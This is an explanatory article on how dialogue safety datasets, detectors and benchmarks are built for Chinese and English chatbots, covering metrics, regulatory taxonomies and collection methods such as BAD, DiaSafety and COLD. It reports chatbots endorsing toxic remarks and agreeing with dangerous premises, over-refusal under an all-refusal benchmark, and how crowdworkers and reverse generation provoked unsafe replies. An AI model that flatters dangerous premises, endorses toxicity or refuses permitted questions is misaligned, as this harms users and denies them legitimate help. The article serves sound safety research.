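# Automated construction of dialogue safety datasets for Chinese and English language models

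## What are dialogue safety datasets, and what are they for?

A dialogue safety dataset is a collection of full or partial conversations that developers use to find, detect or correct harmful replies from a conversational model. A conversational model, such as ChatGPT, is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that answers users in a chat. Its unsafe replies may be insults, dangerous medical advice, encouragement of self-harm or help with a crime. The entries come from real chats, social media, paid writers or another language model, and many are labelled, for example as "safe" or "unsafe". *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 openly available safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024, 59 of them in 2024. It used a broad definition that includes tests of social bias.

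### Context and response

The basic unit of a dialogue safety dataset is a context paired with a response. The context is everything before the response being judged, often a single user message, and the response is the model's reply.

Some responses, such as threats and slurs, are recognisably unsafe whatever came before them, while others are unsafe only in context. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, give the example of "I think so", which is harmless alone but becomes an endorsement when it follows a bigoted remark about an ethnic group. They call this context-sensitive unsafety, and apply the term only to responses that are safe on their own but unsafe as a reply to their context.

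The same thing happens in Chinese. *Chinese Offensive Language Detection* (Xiao, Bouamor and Zaghouani, 2024) describes an online comment that praises someone's professional skill, but mocks the doctor when it appears under a news report about a medical accident. A list of forbidden words cannot catch this because the words themselves are complimentary.

Current systems still face this problem over longer stretches of conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) concerns requests that look ordinary alone but mean something different after earlier signs of distress, including signs from a separate conversation. Here the harmless-looking message is the user's request, while Sun and colleagues looked at the model's reply. In both cases, a judge who sees only that message will misjudge it.

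### Three uses of one exchange

In an invented exchange, a user writes that he has had six beers, but the drive home takes only ten minutes and he knows the road. The model answers, "Sounds good, have a safe trip!" Nobody would object to that answer without seeing the user's message.

Developers can turn this exchange into three products. One is an entry in a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models. A benchmark needs only the user's message. The tester gives it to a model, collects several replies, and has people, a classifier or another language model (a judge model) decide which replies are unsafe. *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that generates the user's message, or context, from a given reply. The study collected ten replies to each context and called the unsafe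 share the context's induction success rate. If three of the ten replies encourage the driver to drive, the rate is 30%. An adversarial context is one that someone wrote or chose because it is likely to draw an unsafe response. It need not be hostile, and the driver's message is friendly.

The driver's case also shows why a benchmark's definition of failure matters, since he has not asked for anything that a model could refuse. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing multilingual benchmarks because they score whether a model refuses, and so miss models that agree with a user's dangerous premise.

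The exchange can also be used to train a detector, a model that labels prompts or responses safe or unsafe (also called a guard model or guardrail). In this case, the prompt and response are kept together and labelled "unsafe". The training set should also include similar exchanges labelled "safe", such as the same "have a safe trip" in reply to someone who is taking the night bus. Without them, the detector might learn to flag any mention of beer or any goodbye. Developers can use the detector to block a reply, replace it with a prepared one, clean other training data or count unsafe replies in a benchmark.

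A safety training set keeps the driver's message but replaces the reply with one worth imitating, such as advice to leave the car and call a taxi, with instructions for finding one. The developer then trains the conversational model further on many such pairs. Specialists may write the replies on delicate subjects. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal replies to mental-health prompts, among other tasks.

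Public datasets serve these purposes unevenly. Röttger and colleagues found that 112 of the 144 datasets (77.8%) were made only for evaluation, while just six (4.2%) consisted of good exchanges made for training. Developers who rely on open data will therefore find many datasets for testing whether a model fails, but few examples of how it should respond.

### How to measure a detector, and the people who label its data

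Suppose that people have read 100 replies and found 20 of them unsafe. A detector then labels the same replies:

| | Detector: unsafe | Detector: safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People: unsafe | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| People: safe | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are correct, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of the unsafe replies that the detector catches, 16 of 20, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

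$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In this example it comes to 73%. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is higher at 88% but less informative, because a detector that called every reply safe would still reach 80%. That detector's accuracy rises as unsafe replies become rarer. In the data from *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), only 3.7% of the prompt–response pairs are harmful, so it would score 96.3%.

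Precision also depends on how common unsafe replies are, so a precision figure from a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision on live traffic. If the detector in the table checked 10,000 replies, 1% of them unsafe, and made mistakes at the same rates, it would catch 80 of the 100 unsafe replies and raise 990 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. OpenAI compares the difficulty to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

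Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on DiaSafety, their English dataset of context-sensitive cases, once with the context and once with the response alone. Average F1 across the safe class and five categories of unsafe reply was 84.0% with context and 70.6% without. The gain was largest for replies that offend the user indirectly (from 63.0% to 85.2%) and small for unqualified medical advice (from 90.9% to 94.5%), which is easy to recognise from its vocabulary.

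All of these scores treat the human labels as the truth, so it matters whether the humans agree. Inter-annotator agreement measures how consistently different people (annotators) label the same items. The plain percentage flatters them, since two people who mark most things "safe" will often agree by luck. The kappa statistic corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each mark 20 replies in 100 as unsafe, chance alone gives 68% agreement (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Should they actually agree on 80 replies, kappa is only 0.375.

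Agreement between annotators varies widely. DiaSafety's human labels reached 0.37 overall. In *COLD*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) reported 0.819 for the test set of their Chinese dataset of offensive comments. Context probably makes judgement harder, but the two projects also differed in language, guidelines and workforce. Deng and colleagues trained 17 annotators for the task, while Sun and colleagues hired workers on an online marketplace. Experts disagree too, as OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict on a model response in only 71% to 77% of cases, a percentage not corrected for chance.

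### Why developers want to automate the work

Chatbots rarely give unsafe replies in ordinary use. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of shared conversations from five chatbot platforms, reports that 3.0% to 5.8% of its conversations contain a toxic model reply, depending on the detector. In *WildChat* (2024), a log of ChatGPT conversations, at least one of two detectors flagged 6.58% of the chatbot's turns, and the share fell steadily after the spring of 2023. These figures give an order of magnitude at best, because the detectors look for toxic language. They would miss the cheerful reply to the drunk driver, and they may flag harmless replies.

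Particular kinds of risk are much rarer. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. Someone reading messages at random would have to read about two million to find a thousand with indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and about ten million to find a thousand with possible signs of psychosis or mania. These messages are only risky contexts, and many of them will have received an acceptable reply.

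*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may behave safely throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. A failure that occurs once in a million requests has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000, but it will occur roughly a thousand times over a billion requests. Waiting for such failures to appear by themselves is a poor method, so dataset builders look for contexts that provoke them.

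Human labour is the second constraint. Sun and colleagues paid workers about US$25 an hour and, for the categories labelled by hand, gave each item to three workers. If each worker needs a minute per pair, labelling one pair costs $1.25. If one candidate in twenty is unsafe, finding a thousand unsafe pairs costs $25,000, not including the cost of writing better replies. This estimate is rough, but it shows why so many datasets stay small. Röttger and colleagues found that nearly half of the datasets in their review were hand-written, mostly by the researchers who created them. Datasets of a thousand entries or fewer, the smallest of which has 40 prompts, tended to be hand-written.

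Models change quickly, and a safety test can soon become too easy for them. OpenAI built a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, choosing cases likely to draw bad replies so that its models would not yet score near the top. By OpenAI's own automated grading, the earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 27% of the time, and the updated version of October 2025 did so 92% of the time. That left little room to measure further improvement, and a team that writes its cases by hand would have to write a new set after such an update.

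### What automation can spoil

Errors in automatic labels spread. If a detector that ignores context marks the drunk driver's exchange as safe, a new detector trained on that label will learn to pass similar replies. A benchmark that uses the new detector for grading will then rate a model that makes the same mistake as safe, and the scores will not reveal the error. A mismatch between training data and use has a similar effect. *ToxicChat* (2023), a dataset of real prompts to chatbots, showed that established toxicity detectors failed on such prompts, and that training on its own data worked better than training on older datasets ten times as large.

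Repetition is harder to notice, because a language model can write a thousand contexts that express only thirty ideas in different words. Zhang and colleagues checked their generated contexts by measuring how often short sequences of words recur. This is a sensible check, but it detects repeated wording better than repeated ideas. Reusing older datasets adds to the problem. In the *SafetyPrompts* review, 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 drew partly or wholly on older ones, compared with 10 of 43 from 2023.

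Datasets generated by language models also carry the models' biases. Language models alone wrote 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023 in that review, most commonly some version of GPT-3.5. Anything such a model seldom or never generates will be missing from the test. Xiao and colleagues mention a Chinese phrase that wishes a family wealth in Mandarin but death in Cantonese-speaking areas. A generator or labeller that has learned only the Mandarin sense will consistently treat the curse as a good wish. People make mistakes too, and Sun and colleagues concede that DiaSafety probably contains some wrong labels, but three annotators from different places are less likely to make the same mistake than three copies of a model.

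### From early chatbots to assistants, and from English to Chinese

Researchers developed many of these methods on Blender, DialoGPT (a version of the language model GPT-2 trained further on Reddit threads) and Plato-2, which are chatbots built for small talk. These chatbots insulted users, expressed prejudices and agreed too readily. Sun and colleagues suspected that Blender's training in empathy had made it more inclined to agree with toxic remarks. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the field turned to instruction-following models, which carry out a wide range of requests and are trained to decline dangerous ones. Tests began to use questions and instructions instead of sentences for the model to complete. Röttger and colleagues also count 13 datasets, published from August 2023 onward, of "jailbreaks", which are prompts built to get past a model's safety training. Failure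 rates measured on Blender or DialoGPT are therefore a poor guide to how a current assistant behaves, but the methods for building the data are less dated.

Chinese resources came later than English ones. When Deng and colleagues published COLD in 2022, they knew of no other open Chinese dataset for offensive language in general. Online communities and developers of Chinese models still relied mostly on blacklists of words. Moderation on Zhihu and Weibo had made offensive posts sparse, so collectors had to search for them by keyword and topic. Translating English data avoided this search but captured little of the culture and wordplay on which Chinese insults depend.

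*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis et al., 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024. It found that Chinese was the second most studied language but had only about a tenth as much research as English, and that the gap was growing. Of the 144 datasets in *SafetyPrompts*, 113 are only in English and ten only in Chinese. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026), however, found Chinese in 22 of the datasets it reviewed, more than any other language except English. That review includes machine-translated benchmarks and counts Simplified and Traditional Chinese as one language.

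## Who decides what counts as unsafe in Chinese and in English?

A dataset's labels depend on its taxonomy, the list of harm categories that its makers give to annotators or to a labelling model. Most lists have a category for a cheerful reply to a drunk driver, but a satirical verse about a head of state is harder to classify. An annotator may have to mark the verse unsafe if the list includes damage to the national image, but will probably mark it safe if the only relevant category is false claims about public figures. Each label would be correct under its own list. A kappa statistic would not reveal the difference, because annotators on the same project use the same list.

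Governments, companies and researchers write lists of what counts as unsafe. Chinese standards bodies publish one as part of the rules for chatbots, and companies write policies for their own products. Researchers often start from ethical concerns or from failures they have seen. For example, Sun and colleagues' categories for DiaSafety describe ways a chatbot's reply can go wrong, such as offending the user or giving medical advice without qualifications.

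In China, some of the organisations that help draft safety requirements also build benchmarks and detectors. The telecoms operator China Unicom, Alibaba Cloud and Tsinghua University all helped draft TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A China Unicom team later built a benchmark from the document, Alibaba's Qwen team publishes a widely tested detector, and Tsinghua researchers helped build another.

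### What Chinese rules require

The binding text is the 2023 Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 17 provides for a security assessment. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, the document from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets the standard for this assessment. A provider that files its service with the authorities should carry out the assessment and submit a report. The TC260 document has separate sections on a keyword library, a bank of test questions, a second bank for testing refusals, and classification models.

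In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a revised version as a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The GB/T prefix marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction lists filing and registration among its uses. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that published English translations of both documents, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are in such a competitive industry.

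Both versions are based on a list of 31 risks. The number has not changed since the October 2023 draft, in which Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* counted 31 risks in five categories. Much of the content predates chatbots, and Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* found that the draft's prohibitions generally matched China's existing rules for online content but did not copy them in full.

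*CHiSafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024), the China Unicom benchmark, divides 31 risks into five areas. Eight risks are violations of values, from inciting subversion to pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as unfair competition, and seven are infringements of other people's rights, including their health, privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to services such as medical information, where mistakes can do serious harm.

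Several requirements in the national standard affect anyone who builds safety data in China. A provider must sample each source of training data before and after collecting from it, and must reject the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content with any of the first 29 risks. People or machines may label the data, but if the data teaches a model to reply safely, someone other than the labeller must approve every item. A vote among language models could therefore prepare such a dataset, but a person would still have to review it.

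The standard also suggests that providers keep a bank of adversarial contexts, which it describes as questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs", and retest the model on them after every update.

At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks. How strict that is depends on the questions, since a model could pass comfortably on everyday requests and fail on adversarial ones. The rate also combines all the risks, so if each risk supplied an equal share of the questions, a model could fail every question about one risk, pass all the others, and still score about 97%.

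The standard requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal or unhealthy content. The model must answer all other questions, so on paper, over-refusal also breaks the standard.

### How CHiSafetyBench turns the list into questions

Zhang, Lei and colleagues wrote or adapted 1,567 multiple-choice questions and 563 open ones. The multiple-choice questions test whether a model recognises a risk, for instance by having it pick which of four acts does not invade someone's privacy. The open questions test whether it refuses.

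The team decided against letting language models write the questions, reasoning that models tend to produce material they can already handle. They took many of the multiple-choice questions from SafetyBench, a Chinese–English benchmark, and filled the gaps through web searches. They wrote the single-turn open questions by hand. For open questions that follow an earlier conversation, they started from HarmfulQA, an English dataset, and translated it.

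A judge model, Qwen-72B, sorted the replies into harmful answers, harmless answers, plain refusals and refusals with responsible guidance. Its labels for 563 sampled replies correlated with the majority vote of three people at 0.815 to 0.842, depending on the measure.

The best of ten Chinese models answered 91.13% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and the worst 41.16%. Qwen1.5-110B-Chat had the highest refusal rate on the open questions, at only 69.98%, but it gave harmful answers to just 0.36% of them. The judge considered nearly all of its answers to the remaining 30% harmless. On discrimination, it refused 53.47% of the questions and gave no harmful answers.

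The refusal rate counts those harmless answers as failures, because the benchmark requires a model to refuse every open question. One such question asks why people in the western region are generally poor. It rests on a stereotype, but a good answer could correct the stereotype and explain regional differences in income. Under the national standard issued a year later, a model should arguably answer the question, since it is neither obviously extreme nor an obvious attempt to obtain illegal content. A developer who trained a model to refuse all 563 questions might well end up with one that refuses too much. The share of harmful answers is more useful here than the refusal rate.

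The models' refusal rates were 25 to 50 percentage points lower on questions with a conversation history than on those without, and Yi-6B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.87% to 21.78%. History may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets also contain different questions, one set written in Chinese and the other largely translated from English.

The open questions cover only discrimination and violations of values. The other three areas have only multiple-choice questions. The drunk driver's message belongs under physical and mental health, so it would not be included in the open questions, the part of the benchmark that tests a model's own replies.

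### What ChineseSafe counts as unsafe

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ChineseSafe*, worked on a much larger scale and with a shorter list. Their dataset has 205,034 examples, of which 102,227 are safe. The unsafe ones fall into four classes and ten sub-classes:

| Class | Sub-classes |
|---|---|
| Illegal activities | Political sensitivity, pornography, criminal conduct |
| Ethics and morality | Discrimination, swear words, ethical impropriety |
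| Health and privacy | Physical health, mental health, privacy leakage |
| Variant and homophonic words | (no further division) |

The last class covers spellings that replace a sensitive word with characters that look or sound similar, as gambling advertisers do to get past moderators. This is a method of disguise, and the message itself could belong to any of the other classes.

The team reused an existing Chinese safety dataset for common risks. The dataset had little on politics, pornography or disguised words, so they collected examples of these from Twitter, which mainland China blocks. They also used published lists of sensitive words, taking five examples for each word.

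ChineseSafe tests whether a model can recognise unsafe text, using yes-or-no questions. A model that recognises a dangerous request may still comply with it. Among 26 models, DeepSeek-LLM-67B-Chat had the highest accuracy, 76.76%, on test sets with equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts. GPT-4o reached 73.78%, with a precision of 97.75% on unsafe texts but a recall of only 48.66%.

GPT-4o may have failed to understand the texts it missed, or it may have applied a different definition of unsafe. Some of the published examples make the second explanation plausible. Under physical health, the dataset includes someone who finds exercise tiring and would rather watch television in bed. Under political sensitivity, it includes a question about whether corruption among officials must be hard to eradicate if it is still common. Many annotators would mark both as safe. Zhang, Gao and colleagues report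 results by category only for the open models, so it is unclear which categories GPT-4o's misses fall into.

Among those open models, DeepSeek-LLM-67B-Chat was right on 83.44% of the political test but only 61.71% of the physical health test. Political texts collected with the help of word lists may be easier to spot than remarks about unhealthy habits, so the gap does not show that the model understands politics better than health.

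### A Chinese list beside a general one

In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a detector for Chinese whose categories are also divided into 31 risks and five areas. They cite the Interim Measures, the rules on online content and the Civil Code as the basis for these categories, and argue that existing lists suit English or general multilingual use.

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) contains a general list of what counts as unsafe. The list follows no single country's law and is meant to cover widely recognised social and ethical concerns. It is not strictly an English list, because it comes from a Chinese company and serves a detector for 119 languages. The table matches the two lists by their definitions.

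| CHILLGuard category | Closest Qwen3Guard category |
|---|---|
| **Core socialist values** | |
| Inciting subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system | None of its own |
| Endangering national security or damaging the national image | None of its own |
| Inciting separatism, undermining unity and stability | None of its own |
| Terrorism and extremism | Violent; Unethical Acts |
| Ethnic hatred | Unethical Acts |
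| Violence, obscenity and pornography | Violent; Sexual Content |
| False and harmful information | Politically Sensitive Topics, in part |
| Other content prohibited by law | Non-violent Illegal Acts, in part |
| **Discrimination** | |
| Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other (nine categories) | Unethical Acts |
| **Commercial violations** | |
| Intellectual property | Copyright Violation |
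| Business ethics | Unethical Acts |
| Trade secrets; monopoly and unfair competition; other commercial offences | Non-violent Illegal Acts, in part |
| **Other people's rights** | |
| Physical and mental health | Suicide & Self-Harm; Violent |
| Portrait rights | None of its own |
| Reputation; honour | Unethical Acts (defamation) |
| Privacy; personal information | Personally Identifiable Information |
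| Other rights | No fixed match |
| **Specific services** | |
| Inaccurate content | None, except political falsehoods |
| Unreliable content | None |

Some differences are only in the level of detail. CHILLGuard has nine categories for discrimination, while Qwen3Guard puts all of it under Unethical Acts, together with insults, threats and defamation. Someone merging the two datasets could convert the nine labels into one automatically, but would have to relabel the data to go the other way. Qwen3Guard in turn separates suicide and self-harm from other dangers to health. It also has a category, missing from CHILLGuard, for prompts that try to override a model's instructions.

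The political categories in Qwen3Guard and CHILLGuard differ in substance. Qwen3Guard's Politically Sensitive Topics covers only the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false claims about governments, history or public figures, when these could deceive the public or cause social harm. It excludes opinions and true but embarrassing facts about a government. CHILLGuard's category for damage to the national image has no such condition in its title.

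These gaps show up when detectors are tested on other groups' data. On the test set of Yu and colleagues, the detector ShieldGemma-9B scored an F1 of 55.22 out of 100 for terrorism and extremism, but 1.12 for subversion. A detector's published list of categories also doesn't fully predict what it will flag. Qwen3Guard-8B's list has no category for subversion, yet it scored 78.53 there in its stricter setting, perhaps because many of those texts also contain violence or false claims, or because the detector learned a broader rule from its training data than its makers wrote down.

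### Political content

Chinese developers have a practical reason to label political content. A company offering a chatbot to the public in China has to satisfy the regulator, and a dataset without political categories would leave out an obvious way to fail. Zhang, Gao and colleagues describe the weaknesses they found as "legal risks in China". Laws shape other taxonomies too. Qwen3Guard's general list, for example, includes copyright and defamation, whose legal limits vary from country to country.

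Critics can reply that defamation and copyright infringement have identifiable victims, whereas a text that damages the national image may hurt nobody and may even be true. Labelling such a text a "violation of core socialist values" means that it conflicts with the state's rules on speech, not that it causes harm. CSET's introduction to the TC260 document makes a related distinction. It describes some of the listed risks, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information, as widely recognised internationally. It calls others, including guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system and history, specific to the country's "tightly censored" internet.

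The broad label makes the problem worse because it covers very different things. CHiSafetyBench puts 318 open questions under violations of values, of which 93 concern subversion, national security or separatism. The other 225 concern terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information and other illegal content, much of which developers elsewhere would also want their models to handle carefully. Qwen1.5-110B-Chat refused 82.70% of the 318 questions, but that figure alone doesn't show how the refusals were divided between the two groups. The results for finer categories, which Zhang, Lei and colleagues give in an appendix, are a better guide.

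Even a narrow category such as "endangering national security" could cover both a leak that puts lives at risk and an unwelcome opinion, and an annotator who has only that label cannot record the difference. Errors then have political consequences, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms and over-censorship may affect legitimate discussion.

For the three political categories, scores on these datasets are reasonable evidence about compliance in China but weak evidence about harm. Dataset builders could use separate fields to record the rule a text may break and the person it may injure. A developer in another country could then use the examples on self-harm or fraud without also teaching a model Chinese speech rules. With a single "unsafe" label, that developer would first have to review the political items and decide which to keep.

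### The "controversial" label

Qwen Team responded to disagreements of this kind by adding a third label. "Unsafe" means harmful in most situations, and "safe" means harmless in most. "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or may be judged differently across applications. For example, a question about the effects of a recreational drug might be appropriate on a health service but not in an app for children. The operator chooses between a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe.

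The choice between loose and strict mode makes a large difference even among English tests. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real prompts to chatbots, the 8B model has an F1 of 82.8 in loose mode and only 68.9 in strict mode. On Aegis, another English safety dataset, strict mode does better, with 91.4 against 76.0 in loose mode. The makers of the two datasets evidently set different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, so no single setting could suit both. A detector with only two labels would have scored worse on one of them for reasons that have little to do with its ability.

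The team divided their training data into two halves, trained a stricter and a more permissive model on each half, and used these models to label the other half. They labeled an item "controversial" when the two models disagreed on it. The label thus records disagreement between models that one company trained on its own data. It may not match disagreement between people, and it does not represent any government's position. If both models label a satirical verse safe, it remains "safe" in strict mode too, even if a Chinese regulator would object to it.

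Strictness is also a single scale, but real policies vary by topic. A newspaper might want a detector to be strict about suicide but relaxed about politics, while a provider in China might need it to be strict about both. Qwen3Guard outputs a category as well as a severity, so an operator can write a separate rule for each topic, though someone still has to decide what those rules should be.

The "controversial" label also covers two kinds of doubt that need different remedies. It could be applied to a question about drug doses, where more of the conversation might show that the user is a nurse. A request for satire about a head of state could get the same label, but more context won't settle whether a chatbot should write it.

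## How do people and classifiers collect unsafe dialogues together?

Before language models could write whole datasets, researchers divided the work of finding unsafe examples between people and classifiers. In model-in-the-loop collection, a classifier picks likely candidates from a large pool, people check them, and the team retrains the classifier on the checked examples. The Chinese dataset COLD and the English dataset DiaSafety were built this way. A slightly older English dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), relied more on human ingenuity.

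### Paying people to provoke a chatbot

To build BAD, described in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) hired crowdworkers to chat with English chatbots and try to get offensive replies. Some of the same researchers had earlier asked people to write toxic messages that a classifier would miss. In BAD, the crowdworkers targeted the chatbots instead, so the dataset records the chatbots' own failures.

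Each conversation had 14 turns, and the worker spoke first. The worker had to keep the chat natural while trying to elicit an unsafe reply. After each reply, the worker guessed what share of the population would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or half or more. At least three other workers then judged every message as safe or as hate speech, a personal attack, profanity or other offensive language. A reply counted as unsafe if the worker in the conversation had chosen "half or more", or if at least half of all its judges had called it unsafe. This rule gives extra weight to the person who followed the chat most closely, though that person was also trying to elicit unsafe replies. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was 0.53 for the choice between safe and offensive.

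The full dataset has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. The training portion has 5,080 conversations and 69,274 messages, which match the rounded figures in the paper's introduction (5,000 and 70,000). About 40% of all messages are offensive, and the workers wrote two-thirds of those. Roughly four in five conversations contain at least one offensive reply from the chatbot.

Insulting the chatbot was the easiest way to get an unsafe reply. Chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages, but to only 12.9% of safe ones. Xu and colleagues also tried telling workers to ask open questions about sensitive topics and avoid obvious profanity. This roughly doubled the odds that a worker would rate a reply unsafe, and cut the odds that the worker's own message was offensive by about 30%. When independent judges rated the replies, though, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by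 only about a fifth, so part of the improvement may come from how workers graded their own success.

Training on BAD made detectors better at handling adversarial conversations. A detector trained on BAD and older datasets reached an F1 of 80.8 on unsafe messages in BAD's test set, while the best one trained without BAD reached 61.5. A version that was given each message without the preceding conversation still scored 78.3, which suggests that most of the gain came from the adversarial material rather than the context. Xu and colleagues then used the detector as a filter that changed the subject whenever it detected an unsafe message. On 180 adversarial contexts, the filter raised the share of safe replies from their main chatbot, a version of Blender, from 55% to 94.4%.

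The design has limits that more money would not remove. It covers only attacks that workers think to try and that succeed against those particular chatbots. Every worker was trying to provoke unsafe replies, so we can learn little from the data about users who get a bad reply by accident while asking for help. The categories cover only offensive language. The annotators were English speakers in the United States, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote can miss what offends a smaller group.

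The other obstacle is the human effort required, since people typed nearly 40,000 messages to obtain about 10,000 unsafe replies. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues later used reverse generation to extend the dataset into BAD+.

### Responses that are harmless on their own

Sun and colleagues designed DiaSafety for replies like the one to the drunk driver. They defined six categories of context-sensitive unsafety and collected 11,492 context-response pairs, of which 5,181 are unsafe. The last column of the table shows how well their classifier, which sees both context and response, recognised each unsafe category.

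| Category | What the response does | Pairs | Source of labels | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Offending User | Insults the user indirectly, for example through sarcasm | 1,521 | People | 85.2 |
| Risk Ignorance | Overlooks a danger to the user's mental or physical health | 1,940 | People | 77.2 |
| Unauthorized Expertise | Gives medical advice without being qualified | 2,611 | Classifier | 94.5 |
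| Toxicity Agreement | Endorses a toxic message | 3,210 | Classifier | 94.5 |
| Biased Opinion | Expresses prejudice about a social group | 2,210 | People | 66.0 |
| Sensitive Topic Continuation | Takes a side on a controversial topic | none | – | – |

The team left Sensitive Topic Continuation out of the data because people in different regions and cultures disagree about which topics are sensitive. The driver's exchange belongs under Risk Ignorance, although much of that category's data comes from posts about mental health.

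Most of the pairs are real conversations from Reddit. The team searched for keywords and skipped forums where unsafe dialogue is rare, such as those about music and food. It also reused existing datasets. It took replies from medical consultations as candidates for Unauthorized Expertise, since advice that is proper from a doctor may be unsafe from a general chatbot. The team also gave DialoGPT and Blender contexts that seemed likely to elicit unsafe responses and kept their replies. It then used Detoxify, an existing toxicity detector, to remove openly toxic responses.

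People labelled the three categories assigned to them in two stages. Workers first saw each response alone, and the team discarded any that the workers judged unsafe. Workers then judged the remaining responses again, this time with their contexts. This isolates the effect of context, since a response such as "Sounds good, have a safe trip!" would pass the first stage and fail the second. To find enough candidates, the team labelled 100 examples itself, trained a classifier on them, sent workers the responses it rated most likely to be unsafe, and retrained it on their labels. The team ran this process three times.

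The other two categories had patterns simple enough for automatic labelling. One classifier detected medical advice, and the other detected signs of agreement. People checked a random sample of 200 and found that the labels were right in 92% of cases for Unauthorized Expertise and 93% for Toxicity Agreement. These categories make up just over half of DiaSafety, so at that accuracy about 430 pairs have the wrong label.

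Automatic labels also make the scores harder to interpret. Classifiers labelled only the two categories with an F1 of 94.5%, including their test pairs, so that score may partly reflect one model reproducing another's rule. People labelled the other categories, but they often disagreed, with a kappa of only 0.24 for Risk Ignorance.

### Can other detectors find these responses?

Sun and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which a detector only had to classify a response as safe or unsafe. The scores are F1 averaged over the two classes.

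| Detector | Response only | Context and response |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detoxify | 40.1 | 59.3 |
| Perspective API, a widely used toxicity service | 40.8 | 58.3 |
| Detector trained on BAD | – | 66.5 |
| Detoxify, after training on DiaSafety | – | 79.9 |
| Sun and colleagues' classifier | – | 85.7 |

Random labels would score 50.8. Detoxify did poorly on responses alone partly because the team had already used it to remove the responses it could catch. The result for the BAD-trained detector is more informative, since its makers had trained it on conversations with chatbots and it still missed many of these cases. Adding a second detector from the same group lowered the score to 61.7. This detector recognises medical topics whether or not the response is dangerous, so it flagged harmless suggestions to see a doctor.

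Sun and colleagues also used the classifier to measure how often chatbots respond unsafely. They had each model give ten responses to every context in the validation and test sets. The medium-sized Blender model offended the user in 4.5% of its responses to contexts from the category for offending users, but it endorsed toxic messages 45.0% of the time.

DiaSafety remains difficult for some newer detectors. In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors on the parts of DiaSafety about emotional and mental health. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a guard model from Meta, reached 0.59, and the older HateBERT reached 0.51.

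Park and colleagues' own method, GAUGE, reached 0.67. It tracks the probabilities that a language model assigns to emotional words as it writes, and estimates whether the response is pushing the conversation in a harmful direction. The score is an improvement, but Park and colleagues calibrated GAUGE on DiaSafety's training data and used the other detectors without adjusting them. A fairer comparison would have been with a classifier trained on the same data, such as the one that Sun and colleagues built.

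### COLD's loop, step by step

Deng and colleagues relied on a classifier much more heavily. COLD contains 37,480 comments from the Chinese platforms Zhihu and Weibo about race, gender and region. The loop produced the labels for the 32,157 comments used in training and development:

1. People label 500 comments as offensive or not, and the team trains a first classifier on them.
2. The classifier gives each comment in a large unlabelled pool a probability of being offensive.
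3. The team sorts the comments into bins according to that probability.
4. An annotator checks about 10% of each bin.
5. If at least 90% of the checked labels are right, the whole bin enters the training set. Otherwise, people relabel the entire bin before it goes in.
6. The team retrains the classifier on the larger set and begins another round.

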